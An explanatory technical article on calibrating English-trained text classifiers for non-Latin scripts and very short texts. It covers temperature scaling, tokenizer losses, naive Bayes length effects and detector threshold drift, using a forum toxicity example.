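# Adjusting the confidence of English-trained classifiers on non-Latin and very short text

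## What classifier confidence means and what it is to dampen it

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, such as toxic and harmless, and returns a probability for each label. Other software often acts on that probability without human review, for example by deleting a forum comment or routing a help desk complaint. Many classifiers were trained mainly on labelled English examples but run on whatever text arrives. Dampening a classifier's confidence means moving its probabilities towards uncertainty on inputs where they are suspect, before anything acts on them.

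Suppose an international forum uses a toxicity classifier trained on English comments. The forum automatically deletes comments labeled toxic and approves comments labeled harmless when the label's probability is at least 0.9. The classifier labels a one-sentence Thai comment toxic with probability 0.97, then labels a comment containing only the word "ok" harmless with the same probability. The forum therefore deletes the first comment and approves the second, although the classifier calculated both probabilities without accounting for how much Thai was in its training data or how little text it had to judge.

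### Confidence and calibration

For each label, the classifier computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If the Thai comment has a logit of 3.5 for toxic and 0 for harmless, the two powers are 33.1 and 1, so the probability of toxic is 33.1/34.1, or 0.97. The confidence of an answer is the probability of its top label, here 0.97, which depends only on the difference between the two logits.

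A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of predictions, and it can differ between the whole set and its subsets. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to each of 1,000 comments and is right on 900 of them, so that it looks perfectly calibrated. If 900 of the comments are English, with 828 right, and 100 are Thai, with 72 right, then the confidence is 2 points too low for English and 18 points too high for Thai. The unit that matters here is therefore the group, meaning inputs that share a script or language and a band of length.

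The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Two bins are enough to see how it works. Say that 60 answers have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80 and a distance of 0.15. Another 40 have a mean confidence of 0.65 and 28 are right, an accuracy of 0.70 and a distance of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. (Guo and colleagues use 15 bins.)

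ECE measures the size of the calibration error but not its direction. Overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy when that difference is positive, includes the direction. In the same example, mean confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.76, so overconfidence is only 0.07, because the low scores in the second bin cancel part of the excess in the first. Direction matters because dampening can only lower scores, which increases the calibration error on answers whose confidence was already too low.

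### Ranking and thresholds

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for deciding which answers to trust. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.76 and 76% are right, its ECE is zero, but the right and wrong answers all have the same score. AUROC measures how well confidence separates them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

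Applications mostly use confidence by setting a threshold above which the system handles an input automatically. Coverage is the share of inputs that clear the threshold, and selective error is the error rate among them. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option in a list. For each model, they chose the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. At these thresholds, average coverage was 85% in English, with a selective error of 5%, and 80% in Tamil, with a selective error of 10%.

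The AUROC of those models also fell, from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil. Dampening cannot reverse this drop, because lowering all the Tamil scores without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. It can make the system more cautious about Tamil as a whole, but no better at distinguishing wrong Tamil answers from right ones.

### The two basic corrections

Linear dampening moves a probability part of the way towards a neutral point:

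p' = π + λ(p − π)

The dampened score is π + λ(p − π), where p is the classifier's probability for a label, π is the neutral point for that label, and λ, the dampening factor, is the share of the distance from the neutral point that is kept. A λ of 1 leaves the score unchanged, and a λ of 0 replaces it with the neutral point. With two labels, a neutral point of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.47, or about 0.78.

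Setting the neutral point to 1/K for K labels treats every label as equally likely when the classifier has no usable evidence. But if only 8% of the forum's comments are toxic, a better guess for an unreadable comment is 0.08 toxic and 0.92 harmless. With the same λ, these neutral points lower the Thai comment's probability of being toxic from 0.97 to 0.61, but lower the probability that "ok" is harmless only from 0.97 to 0.95. A moderator would arguably want this larger reduction for the less common label, provided that the 8% rate also holds for Thai comments and for one-word comments.

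Temperature scaling works on the logits instead. One divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 2 the Thai comment's logits shrink from 3.5 and 0 to 1.75 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.85. Any T above 1 lowers confidence, and as T grows without limit every label approaches 1/K. The top label never changes. Some interfaces return only probabilities and hide the logits, but that is no obstacle: Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the identical answer. They also prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits always preserves the predicted label. (Linear dampening towards 1/K preserves it too, for any λ above 0, but that formula is linear in the probabilities and so falls outside the proof.)

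Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling and knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether a set of probabilities varied too much or too little. Temperature scaling is now an option in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it cut the ECE of a news classifier from 8.0% to 4.1% and that of a film-review classifier from 6.6% to 1.8%. Their paper states that these results depend on fitting T and using it on data from the same distribution. Fitting T on English comments and applying it to a Thai one breaks that condition.

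"Dampening" refers to a practice rather than a single published method. The closest published method to the linear formula is probably ensemble temperature scaling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as a weighted sum of three terms: the temperature-scaled prediction, the original prediction and a uniform 1/K. If the first weight is zero and the other two sum to one, the method reduces to linear dampening towards 1/K. However, it was designed as a more flexible calibrator and doesn't take script or text length into account.

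### Three kinds of English-trained classifier

"English-trained" means that the labelled examples are in English. The underlying model may have been trained on other languages too, and the meaning of a 0.97 confidence score on a Thai sentence depends a good deal on that model.

The oldest kind of classifier counts words. During training it estimates how strongly each word points to each label, and it then combines the estimates for the words in a new text. One example is the Bayes filter in SpamAssassin, a program that sorts spam from legitimate email. The SpamAssassin bug report *Bayes.pm, DECOMPOSE_BODY_TOKENS and Unicode* describes a step in that filter that makes simplified variants of each word ("foo" from "Foo!") by deleting every character outside a permitted set. The set covered Latin letters and digits, so the step deleted nearly all Cyrillic letters and left empty tokens.

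Another kind of classifier uses a neural encoder pretrained only on English. The encoder converts a text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, fitted on the labelled examples, converts those numbers into logits. Detoxify, an open library of toxicity classifiers from the company Unitary, includes two such classifiers. Unitary's model card *unbiased toxic roberta* lists their base models as bert-base-uncased and roberta-base, both English encoders.

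The third kind starts from a model pretrained on many languages and learns the task from English labels. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) studied this approach in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*. They fine-tuned the multilingual encoders mBERT and XLM-R on English data, then measured calibration in languages the fine-tuning data did not cover. Today's decision models largely follow the same approach. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, compared eleven of them and found that the task training is mostly in English where developers document it. Such a classifier has some representation of Thai, but the English labels give no evidence that the boundary it learned between toxic and harmless falls in the right place for Thai.

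The category of English-trained classifiers has no sharp boundary, since Detoxify also offers a multilingual classifier whose labelled data were not only in English. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* lists the classifier's seven training languages and recommends testing it only on those. Six use the Latin alphabet and the other is Russian. Thai is not among them, so this classifier's performance on the forum's Thai comment would also be untested.

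### Script, language and length

A script, or writing system, can be used for many languages. The Burmese script, for example, is also used for Shan, Mon and Karen. GDELT Project's *Translingual 2.0* reports that CLD2, a common language detector, infers the language from the script alone and so labels Shan documents Burmese with 100% confidence.

Script is easy to detect, but it is a poor proxy for risk when deciding where to dampen confidence. Du and colleagues tested 25 models on the same questions in each language. Relative to English, the models lost 2.0 points of accuracy in Russian and 2.2 in Chinese, but 7.3 in Swahili, which uses Latin letters. A rule based on the alphabet would therefore dampen confidence on Russian but not on Swahili. Script is still relevant, since Tamil, Thai, Hindi and Arabic all lost between 4 and 8 points. The major Latin-script languages are not safe by default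 either. Šuppa and Kopčan fitted a threshold on English to allow 5% errors, and it allowed between 7.8% and 12.4% on German and French items of XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

"Very short" is also unclear, because length can be measured in characters, words or tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text before processing it. "Ok" is short by all three measures. Thai is written without spaces between words, so a program that uses spaces to count words will count the forum's Thai sentence as one word, and a length rule based on that count will treat the sentence like "ok". A token count may instead overstate the length, because a tokenizer built for English can split a single Thai word into many tokens.

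The limit also depends on the task. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes its detector as "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, or about 150 to 250 words according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*. An insult can be complete in two words, so there is no reason to expect the same limit for a toxicity classifier. Here "very short" will mostly mean a handful of words.

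### The fixed discount

OpenAI warned about both conditions in its announcement. It recommended the detector only for English and said that on text unlike the training data, the detector was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Turnitin, which sells a similar detector to schools and universities, handles the same two conditions with fixed cut-offs. It requires at least 300 words of prose in an English submission, gives no report for a paper in an unsupported language, and replaces any score from 1% to 19% with an asterisk. The supported languages include Japanese and Arabic but not French, so the restriction depends on which languages Turnitin has chosen to cover, not on the alphabet.

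A team that wants to keep some score for every input may use a cruder rule that discounts every non-Latin input and every short input by a fixed factor. In the notation above, λ is 0.6 if the script is not Latin or the text has fewer than five words, and 1 otherwise, with a neutral point of 0.5. These values are invented, but the following sections test rules of this form. On the forum, the rule lowers both scores of 0.97 to 0.78, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so both comments go to a moderator. Every other Thai comment goes there too, because even a score of 1.0 becomes 0.8.

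The discount improves a score only if it brings it closer to the classifier's actual accuracy, which the rule doesn't measure. If the classifier is right on 78% of the Thai comments it scores at 0.97, the discounted score of 0.78 is correct. If it is right on 55%, the discounted score is still 23 points too high. If one-word comments like "ok" are harmless 97% of the time, the original score was already calibrated, and the discount makes it 19 points too low.

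## What happens when an English-trained classifier reads another script

Suppose a member of the forum posts お誕生日おめでとう, Japanese for "happy birthday". The comment has nine characters and no spaces, and its correct label is "harmless". Before a classifier can score the comment, a program has to turn those characters into numbers. The three kinds of English-trained classifier do this differently, and in some cases the conversion loses almost all of the comment.

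### Word-count models and the intercept

A typical word-count classifier uses logistic regression. Each vocabulary word has a weight, positive for toxic and negative for harmless. To score a text, the classifier multiplies each word's weight by that word's value in the text (a count, or a number derived from one), then adds up the results and a constant called the intercept. It converts the total, z, into the probability that the text is toxic with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), which is softmax for two labels.

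The vocabulary holds only words from the training texts. The standard tool described in scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* ignores all other words, so a text with only new words becomes a row of zeros. The tool splits text at spaces and punctuation, so it treats the birthday greeting as a single nine-letter word and drops it because it is not in the vocabulary. No weight then contributes to z, which equals the intercept.

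With an intercept of −2.2, the predicted probability that the greeting is toxic is 1/(1 + e^2.2), or 0.10, so the classifier labels it harmless with 90% confidence. That just reaches the forum's threshold of 0.9, so the forum approves the comment. Every other comment without a known word gets the same score, so the forum approves those too, including a Japanese death threat, and the AUROC within this group is 0.5.

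The 90% comes from the intercept, which need not match the share of harmless comments even in the training data. Nearly all the English comments contained known words, and training fitted the intercept jointly with the weights of those words. If one in ten Japanese comments is toxic, the score happens to be calibrated, but if three in ten are, it is overconfident by 20 points.

Some word-count classifiers store no vocabulary and instead use a hash function to assign each string to one of a fixed number of columns, by default about a million in scikit-learn. The Japanese "word" then gets a column, and if an English training word has the same one, the classifier applies that word's weight to the greeting. With 100,000 English words, the chance of this is about 9% at the default size and about 32% with 262,144 columns, a setting that scikit-learn suggests for saving memory.

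### One surviving word

Now suppose the member adds a space and "lol" to the greeting, and "lol" is in the vocabulary. Many word-count classifiers use tf-idf values, which are counts adjusted so that rare words have more influence. By default, scikit-learn then divides each value in a text by the vector's length (the square root of the sum of the squared values), so that long texts don't get larger totals than short ones.

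If only one word survives, its value is the length of the vector, so dividing by that length always gives 1, no matter how rare the word is or how often it occurs. Suppose "lol" has a weight of 3.0 because it often appeared with mockery in the training data. Then z is −2.2 + 3.0 = 0.8, and adding "lol" to the birthday greeting raises the probability of toxic from 0.10 to 0.69.

In an English comment of 16 different words with equal tf-idf values, "lol" would have a value of 0.25. If the other words had zero weight, z would be −2.2 + 0.75 = −1.45 and the probability of toxic would be 0.19. "Lol" adds four times as much to z in the Japanese comment because the classifier discards the rest of that comment.

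A web address can have the same effect, though the tool splits it at its punctuation into parts such as "https", "www" and "com", and each contributes part of the vector. If the member types "lol" after the last Japanese character without a space, the tool treats the whole string as one unknown word, and the score goes back to 0.10.

### English-only encoders

A neural encoder's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, and the encoder looks up a learned vector for each token. Tokenizers differ in how they handle characters the list doesn't cover.

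If BERT's tokenizer can't assemble a word from the pieces in its vocabulary, it replaces the entire word with a placeholder called the unknown token. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, and never needs a placeholder because its vocabulary includes every possible byte. Llama 2's tokenizer uses byte fallback, which gives characters in the vocabulary their own tokens and spells out any other character as bytes.

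*Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) compared several tokenizers on Wikipedia text. The table gives the average number of tokens per space-separated word, with the share of unknown tokens in brackets.

| Language | BERT (English) | RoBERTa (English) | XLM-R (multilingual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.38 (0.03%) | 1.32 (0%) | 1.42 (under 0.01%) |
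| Russian | 3.05 (0.02%) | 3.25 (0%) | 1.82 (under 0.01%) |
| Hindi | 1.98 (12%) | 2.84 (0%) | 1.39 (under 0.01%) |
| Korean | 1.60 (60%) | 4.78 (0%) | 2.53 (0.03%) |
| Thai | 2.13 (37%) | 11.79 (0%) | 5.42 (under 0.01%) |

BERT's low figure of 1.60 tokens per word for Korean is misleading. Of those tokens, 60% are unknown, or about 0.95 per word, so the tokenizer has replaced nearly every Korean word with the same symbol. A Korean greeting and a Korean threat of the same length can then be identical inputs, which the classifier must score identically. This is the same as the intercept problem, except that the encoder still receives the number of words and the punctuation.

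Russian has almost no unknown tokens under BERT, because BERT's vocabulary includes Cyrillic letters. Greek has 0.36% unknown tokens under BERT but 40% under the tokenizer of T5, another English model. The loss depends on which characters a tokenizer includes, so knowing the script isn't enough to predict it.

With bytes, nothing is lost. The birthday greeting takes up 27 bytes, three for each character. The GPT-2 tokenizer, whose splits RoBERTa shares, appears as r50k_base among the encodings that OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* compares. It cuts the greeting into 14 tokens:

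- 生, で, と and う get one token each.
- お (which occurs twice), 誕, 日 and め each break into two tokens, one with the first two bytes and one with the third.

The bytes of 誕, for example, are E8 AA 95 in hexadecimal, and they are split into two tokens, E8 AA and 95. Neither token decodes to text on its own, so the Japanese guide *OpenAI 言語モデルごとのエンコーディング一覧* prints a replacement symbol for such fragments.

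One could rebuild the greeting exactly from the 14 tokens, but the encoder has had little opportunity to learn what they mean together. Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimate that RoBERTa's training data contained about 298,000 Japanese tokens out of 28.3 billion, or one in 95,000. For Thai it was about one in a million. (They used an automatic language detector, which makes mistakes, so these are rough figures.)

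Even this small amount of foreign text helps. Blevins and Zettlemoyer also tested how well a linear classifier could identify parts of speech from each encoder's output. In Korean, it was 48% accurate with BERT, 68% with RoBERTa and 80% with XLM-R. A baseline that gives each word its most common tag also scored 68%, so neither English encoder beat it. These classifiers also learned from Korean labels, which an English-trained toxicity classifier doesn't have.

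Some evidence suggests that fragmentation does harm by itself. Manodnya and De Nardi (2026), in *When Multilingual Evaluation Assumptions Fail*, trained small sentiment models from scratch on five languages and changed only the tokenizer. Splitting Hindi, Nepali, Urdu and Arabic text by written syllables gave a macro-F1 (an average of accuracy-like scores over the labels) of 0.74, against 0.68 with ordinary frequency-based pieces. This evidence is weak because it comes from a small workshop paper whose table of results by language only repeats the overall scores, and because the models were not English-trained.

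### Multilingual encoders and the English boundary

Multilingual encoders avoid most of this. In every language Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested, at most 0.03% of XLM-R's tokens were unknown. Some gaps remain. *UNKs Everywhere* (2020), a paper on adapting multilingual models to new scripts, points out that most of mBERT's vocabulary is in Latin script. But Japanese is well covered, and the encoder has been trained on a lot of Japanese text. The remaining difficulty is that all the labelled examples were in English.

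The classifier's final layer computes the position of a text's vector along one direction, which is the z from before. Suppose toxic English comments lie at +3 and harmless ones at −3, so the classifier gets them all right with a confidence of 0.95. Suppose also that the encoder shifts Japanese comments as a group by −3 along this direction and separates toxic from harmless ones only half as widely, by 1.5 on either side of their new midpoint.

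Harmless Japanese comments then lie at −4.5, and the classifier labels them harmless with a confidence of 0.99. Toxic ones lie at −1.5, and it labels those harmless too, with a confidence of 0.82. If half the comments are toxic, accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%, while mean confidence has only fallen from 0.95 to 0.90. (The numbers are invented.)

Fine-tuning on English doesn't prevent this, because the position of Japanese comments has no effect on the training loss. Training reduces the loss by enlarging the logits on English comments that the classifier already gets right, and the same enlarged weights then apply to Japanese. Dampening would work quite well in this example, since the wrong answers have lower confidence than the right ones. A less uniform shift would mix right and wrong answers together at similar confidence levels.

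It is hard to say how often this is the cause. Ahuja and colleagues measured an ECE of 45% for mBERT in Thai on XNLI, against 5% in English, but they did not publish logits. Missing characters are probably not the main cause, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer found only 0.12% unknown tokens for mBERT in Thai, although the two papers may have used different versions of the model. For XLM-R, Ahuja and colleagues found larger calibration errors in languages with less pretraining text, less similar grammar and fewer word pieces in common with English, which fits the idea of a poorly aligned representation. But XNLI has only 15 languages, and these three properties tend to go together, so we can't tell from the correlations which one matters.

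### Does confidence grow far from the training data?

A well-known theorem goes further and shows that confidence can increase as inputs get less familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved it for networks built from linear operations and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Within region l, the logits for an input x are

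f(x) = V_l x + a_l

where V_l is a matrix with one row per label and a_l is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that no V_l has two identical rows. Then for almost every x, and any ε > 0 however small, there is a multiplier α > 0 such that the network's confidence at the input αx is at least 1 − ε. As α grows without limit, the confidence tends to 1.

In the proof, an input moves outwards from the origin in a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one and never leaves. Every logit then changes at a constant rate, and because the rows differ, the rates almost always differ too. The gap between the top logit and the others therefore keeps growing. If the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, a two-label classifier's confidence is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20.

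Hein and colleagues note that temperature scaling doesn't detect such inputs. A temperature of 2 halves the rate at which the gap grows, but the confidence still tends to 1. This is a problem for dampening, at least in networks of this kind, because a single temperature can't be right at every distance.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and XLM-R), because transformers contain operations that are not piecewise linear, such as attention. The theorem also needs inputs that can be arbitrarily large. Hein and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Text inputs can't be scaled up indefinitely either, because an encoder has a finite list of tokens and a maximum length. A Japanese sentence is unfamiliar to the classifier because of which tokens it contains and their order.

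Transformers also use layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such step keeps a network's expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Their main result is for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss, so it's not a guarantee for a fine-tuned BERT. They also show that the guarantee doesn't extend to every set of weights that fits the training data, only to those that training reaches. Even when the output is bounded, confidence can be high. For example, if the gap between two logits can't exceed 10, confidence can still reach 0.99995.

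Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found evidence for the opposite tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested networks on eight datasets, and predictions usually moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. For an ordinary classifier, this constant is the share of each label in the training set. In the image networks they examined most closely, unfamiliar inputs matched the learned weights poorly and produced smaller signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants determined the output. There were exceptions, including images altered to fool the network. Their only text experiment used a classifier of Amazon reviews and did not test a change of script.

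Moving towards the label shares produces low confidence only if the labels are about equally common. If 8% of the training comments were toxic, as on the forum itself, the constant output alone would be enough to get a Japanese comment approved. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that, for networks in general, a plausible constant may be more dangerous than an output that visibly diverges, because people are less likely to suspect it.

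The theorem is good evidence that high confidence doesn't imply the input is familiar. It gives no reason to expect a transformer to be more confident on Japanese text than on English text. Each classifier's confidence has to be measured on both.

### Romanized text, mixed scripts, digits and emoji

Many people who speak languages with non-Latin scripts type them in Latin letters online, and the classifier then matches their words to unrelated English ones instead of matching nothing. The Japanese insult 死ね, "die", becomes "shine". A word-count model has "shine" in its vocabulary and applies the English weight, at full strength if no other word in the text is in its vocabulary. An English-only encoder has a well-trained vector for "shine", with mostly pleasant associations. The word produces no unknown tokens that could flag the problem, and a rule that lowers confidence on non-Latin text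 doesn't apply.

Romanization can still help a model that learns from it. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) compared ways of converting text to a shared set of characters. For languages in scripts the tokenizer did not cover, conversion greatly reduced unknown tokens and improved results. Even a cipher that carried no information about pronunciation or meaning helped, which suggests that the unknown tokens themselves cause part of the damage. However, these results concern task performance and provide little evidence about whether the confidence scores improve.

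When a text mixes scripts, the Latin part can decide the result, as "lol" did above. Ebrahimi and Church (2024), in *Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too*, describe the same effect in encoders. SciBERT, which was trained on English scientific papers, turns about 93% of the tokens in Chinese and Hindi abstracts into unknown tokens, so its output depends on what remains, often numbers or names. They also collected one-line summaries that an English-only model had generated for the search engine Semantic Scholar. The summary of a Japanese paper about ants and aphids in a citrus orchard described a five-year-old boy with encephalitis. Ebrahimi and Church picked these examples by hand, and the model was a text generator rather than a classifier, but the examples show that output can be fluent and have almost no connection to the input.

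Nearly every tokenizer keeps digits, but their meaning can change with the language. In Thai chat, "555" is laughter because the Thai word for five is "ha". In Chinese chat, "88" means "bye-bye", while in English hate speech it is a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler". Suppose a Chinese comment ends with "88" after a comma. A word-count model drops all the Chinese, keeps the number, and gives it the value 1. If the model learned the neo-Nazi meaning in training, it may well label a friendly goodbye toxic.

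The effect of emoji is less predictable because it depends on the tokenizer. scikit-learn's default settings discard emoji, so a comment containing only emoji gets the intercept score of 90% harmless, whether they are hearts or knives. A byte-level tokenizer keeps them, usually as several fragments. An encoder that has learned those fragments from English comments may get some evidence from them about a Japanese comment, provided that Japanese speakers use the emoji in the same way.

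## How the length of a text changes the score

The comment "ok" from the forum example has none of these script problems, since it is English and its one word is in the vocabulary of almost any classifier trained on comments. But the classifier's confidence of 0.97 is based on that one word. Whether such a score is too high or too low depends on how the classifier combines the evidence from separate words. A classifier that adds up the evidence gives its most extreme scores to the longest texts, while one that averages it gives its most erratic scores to the shortest.

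### Adding evidence word by word

Naive Bayes, the word-count method behind many spam filters, adds. During training it estimates how often each word occurs in toxic and in harmless comments. The logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies is the word's log-odds, which is positive if the word points to toxic. For a new comment, the classifier computes

z = log-odds of the prior + sum of the log-odds of the words

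where the prior is the share of toxic comments in the training data. As before, 1/(1 + e^−z) turns z into a probability. If 8% of the training comments were toxic, the prior contributes ln(0.08/0.92), or −2.44.

Suppose every word in a comment has log-odds of 0.2, meaning that it is about 1.2 times as frequent in toxic comments as in harmless ones. With 3 such words, z is −2.44 + 0.6 = −1.84 and the probability of toxic is 0.14. A comment with 100 such words is no more hostile per word, but its z is −2.44 + 20 = 17.56 and its probability of toxic is 0.99999998. The label changes to toxic at 13 words, and the score passes the forum's threshold of 0.9 at 24.

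Near-certainty is unjustified here because the 100 words are not separate pieces of evidence. A comment that mentions a referee will probably mention a goal too, so the second word adds little to the first. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, gives evidence that the probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer, because naive Bayes counts each new word as new information. If the 100 words were worth only 10 independent ones, z would be −0.44 and the correct probability would be 0.39.

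A three-word text leaves much less room for double counting. Even if all three words repeated a single piece of evidence, the correct probability would be 0.10 instead of 0.14. Naive Bayes is therefore overconfident mainly on long texts, and a rule that dampens scores only for short texts would discount the ones that double counting inflates least.

A different problem with short texts is that their scores stay close to the prior. *Early text classification* (2015), which used naive Bayes to classify documents from their first few words, points out that the prior dominates the decision at that stage. This does no harm if the prior holds for short texts. But if 20% of three-word comments are toxic, against 8% of all comments, the three-word comment above should score 0.31, more than twice what it got. *Scalable Text Mining with Sparse Generative Models* (2016) notes that most applications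 leave document length out of the model because it has no practical effect on them, but here it would change the scores.

According to the same work, extreme probabilities don't change the order of the labels for a given document, so they don't harm a program that only needs the top label. They do matter for the forum, which applies one threshold to comments of every length.

### Averaging evidence

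In *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers*, Kołcz and Yih (2007) proposed a version of naive Bayes for spam filtering in which a text's log-odds are a weighted mean of the log-odds of its words, with weights that sum to one. Because a mean can't exceed its largest element, a text with only ambiguous words can't get a confident score, however long it is.

The tf-idf values from the previous section fall between the two methods. If a text has n different words of equal value, each value is 1/√n, so the total grows with √n. The table shows the result for words with log-odds of 0.2 when both labels are equally common.

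| Method | z at 3 words | Probability | z at 100 words | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.60 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.999999998 |
| Dividing by vector length (tf-idf default) | 0.35 | 0.59 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Averaging | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Averaging removes the drift towards 0 and 1, but an average of few words is noisy. Say that the words in harmless comments have mean log-odds of −1 with a standard deviation of 2, and that the classifier labels a comment toxic if the average is above zero. The average of n independent words has a standard deviation of 2/√n. At 100 words that is 0.2, so a harmless comment would have to land five standard deviations above its mean to get the wrong label, which happens about once in 3.5 million comments. At 4 words the standard deviation is 1, and 16% of harmless comments get the wrong label by chance. (If the classifier added the same log-odds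 to the 8% prior, the figure would be about 5%, because the prior pulls short comments towards harmless.)

Neural encoders follow neither rule. The final layer receives as many numbers for "ok" as for a 300-word comment, and how their values change with length depends on training. An encoder can also default to one label when a text contains too little evidence. In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) suspected that their classifier did this. It read descriptions of aid projects and rated each project 0, 1 or 2 for how far it aimed at adapting to climate change.

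Borst and colleagues expected the classifier to give very short descriptions mostly zeros for lack of information. The donors had rated every one of these projects 1 or 2, so even those zeros would count as evidence that the donor had exaggerated. Without true labels, they could only check how often the classifier agreed with the donor. Agreement rose with length, but this is only indirect evidence because the donors' ratings were in dispute. Japan's descriptions had a median of 78 characters, against 315 for the other donors, and Borst and colleagues suggest that this brevity partly explains Japan's high rate of apparent exaggeration.

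### Threshold drift

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) gives the most exact account of how averaging goes wrong. It analyses detectors that identify AI-written text without labelled examples. Such a detector runs a text through a language model, computes a number for each token (such as the probability the model gave it), averages the numbers, and flags the text as machine-written if the average is above a threshold.

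Let the numbers for human text have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If tokens were independent, the average over n tokens would have a standard deviation of σ₀/√n. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so Janga and Zhan replace n with ρn, the effective number of independent tokens, where ρ is a fraction. They also assume the averages are roughly normally distributed.

Now someone sets the threshold τ on human texts of length n₀ so that the detector wrongly flags a share α of them:

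τ = μ₀ + z σ₀/√(ρn₀)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 2.33 for 1%. (It is unrelated to the z above.) At another length n, the threshold is still at τ, but the standard deviation of the averages is now σ₀/√(ρn). Dividing the distance τ − μ₀ by it gives z√(n/n₀), and therefore

false-positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. Both σ₀ and ρ have cancelled, so the result depends only on the original rate and the ratio of the lengths. At half the original length, z√(n/n₀) is 1.64 and a false-positive rate of 1% has become 5%. At a quarter of the length it is 1.16 and the rate is 12.2%. As the text shrinks towards nothing, the rate approaches 50%.

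This version assumes that human texts have the same mean score at every length. If the mean changes with length, the argument of Φ becomes z√(n/n₀) + √(ρn)(μ₀(n₀) − μ₀(n))/σ₀. When short human texts score lower on average than long ones, the added term is positive, so the false-positive rate rises less as texts get shorter, or falls.

The same assumptions give the length a detector needs. If machine text has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, then catching a share 1 − β of it at a false-positive rate of α takes at least

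n* = (1/ρ) × ((z₁₋α σ₀ + z₁₋β σ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₀))²

tokens, where z₁₋β is the corresponding value for β (0.84 for catching 80%). In Janga and Zhan's simulated example, both standard deviations are 1, the means differ by 0.25 and ρ is 0.54. For a 1% false-positive rate and an 80% catch rate, the fraction is (2.33 + 0.84)/0.25 = 12.7, and squaring it and dividing by ρ gives 298 tokens. Because of the square, a detector with half the separation needs four times the text. No choice of threshold reduces n* without giving up something on α or β.

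### Two detectors that fail in opposite directions

Janga and Zhan then tested three real detectors. One averages log-likelihood, the logarithm of each token's probability under GPT-2. Another averages log-rank, the logarithm of each token's position when the model's predictions are sorted from most to least likely. The third, Binoculars, compares how predictable the text is to two related models. The human texts came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and the machine texts came from two open models. They cut each text to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens.

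They set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200-token texts, then applied it at the shorter lengths. The table's second column shows what the formula predicts if the human mean is stable.

| Tokens | Formula | Binoculars | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 30% | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% |

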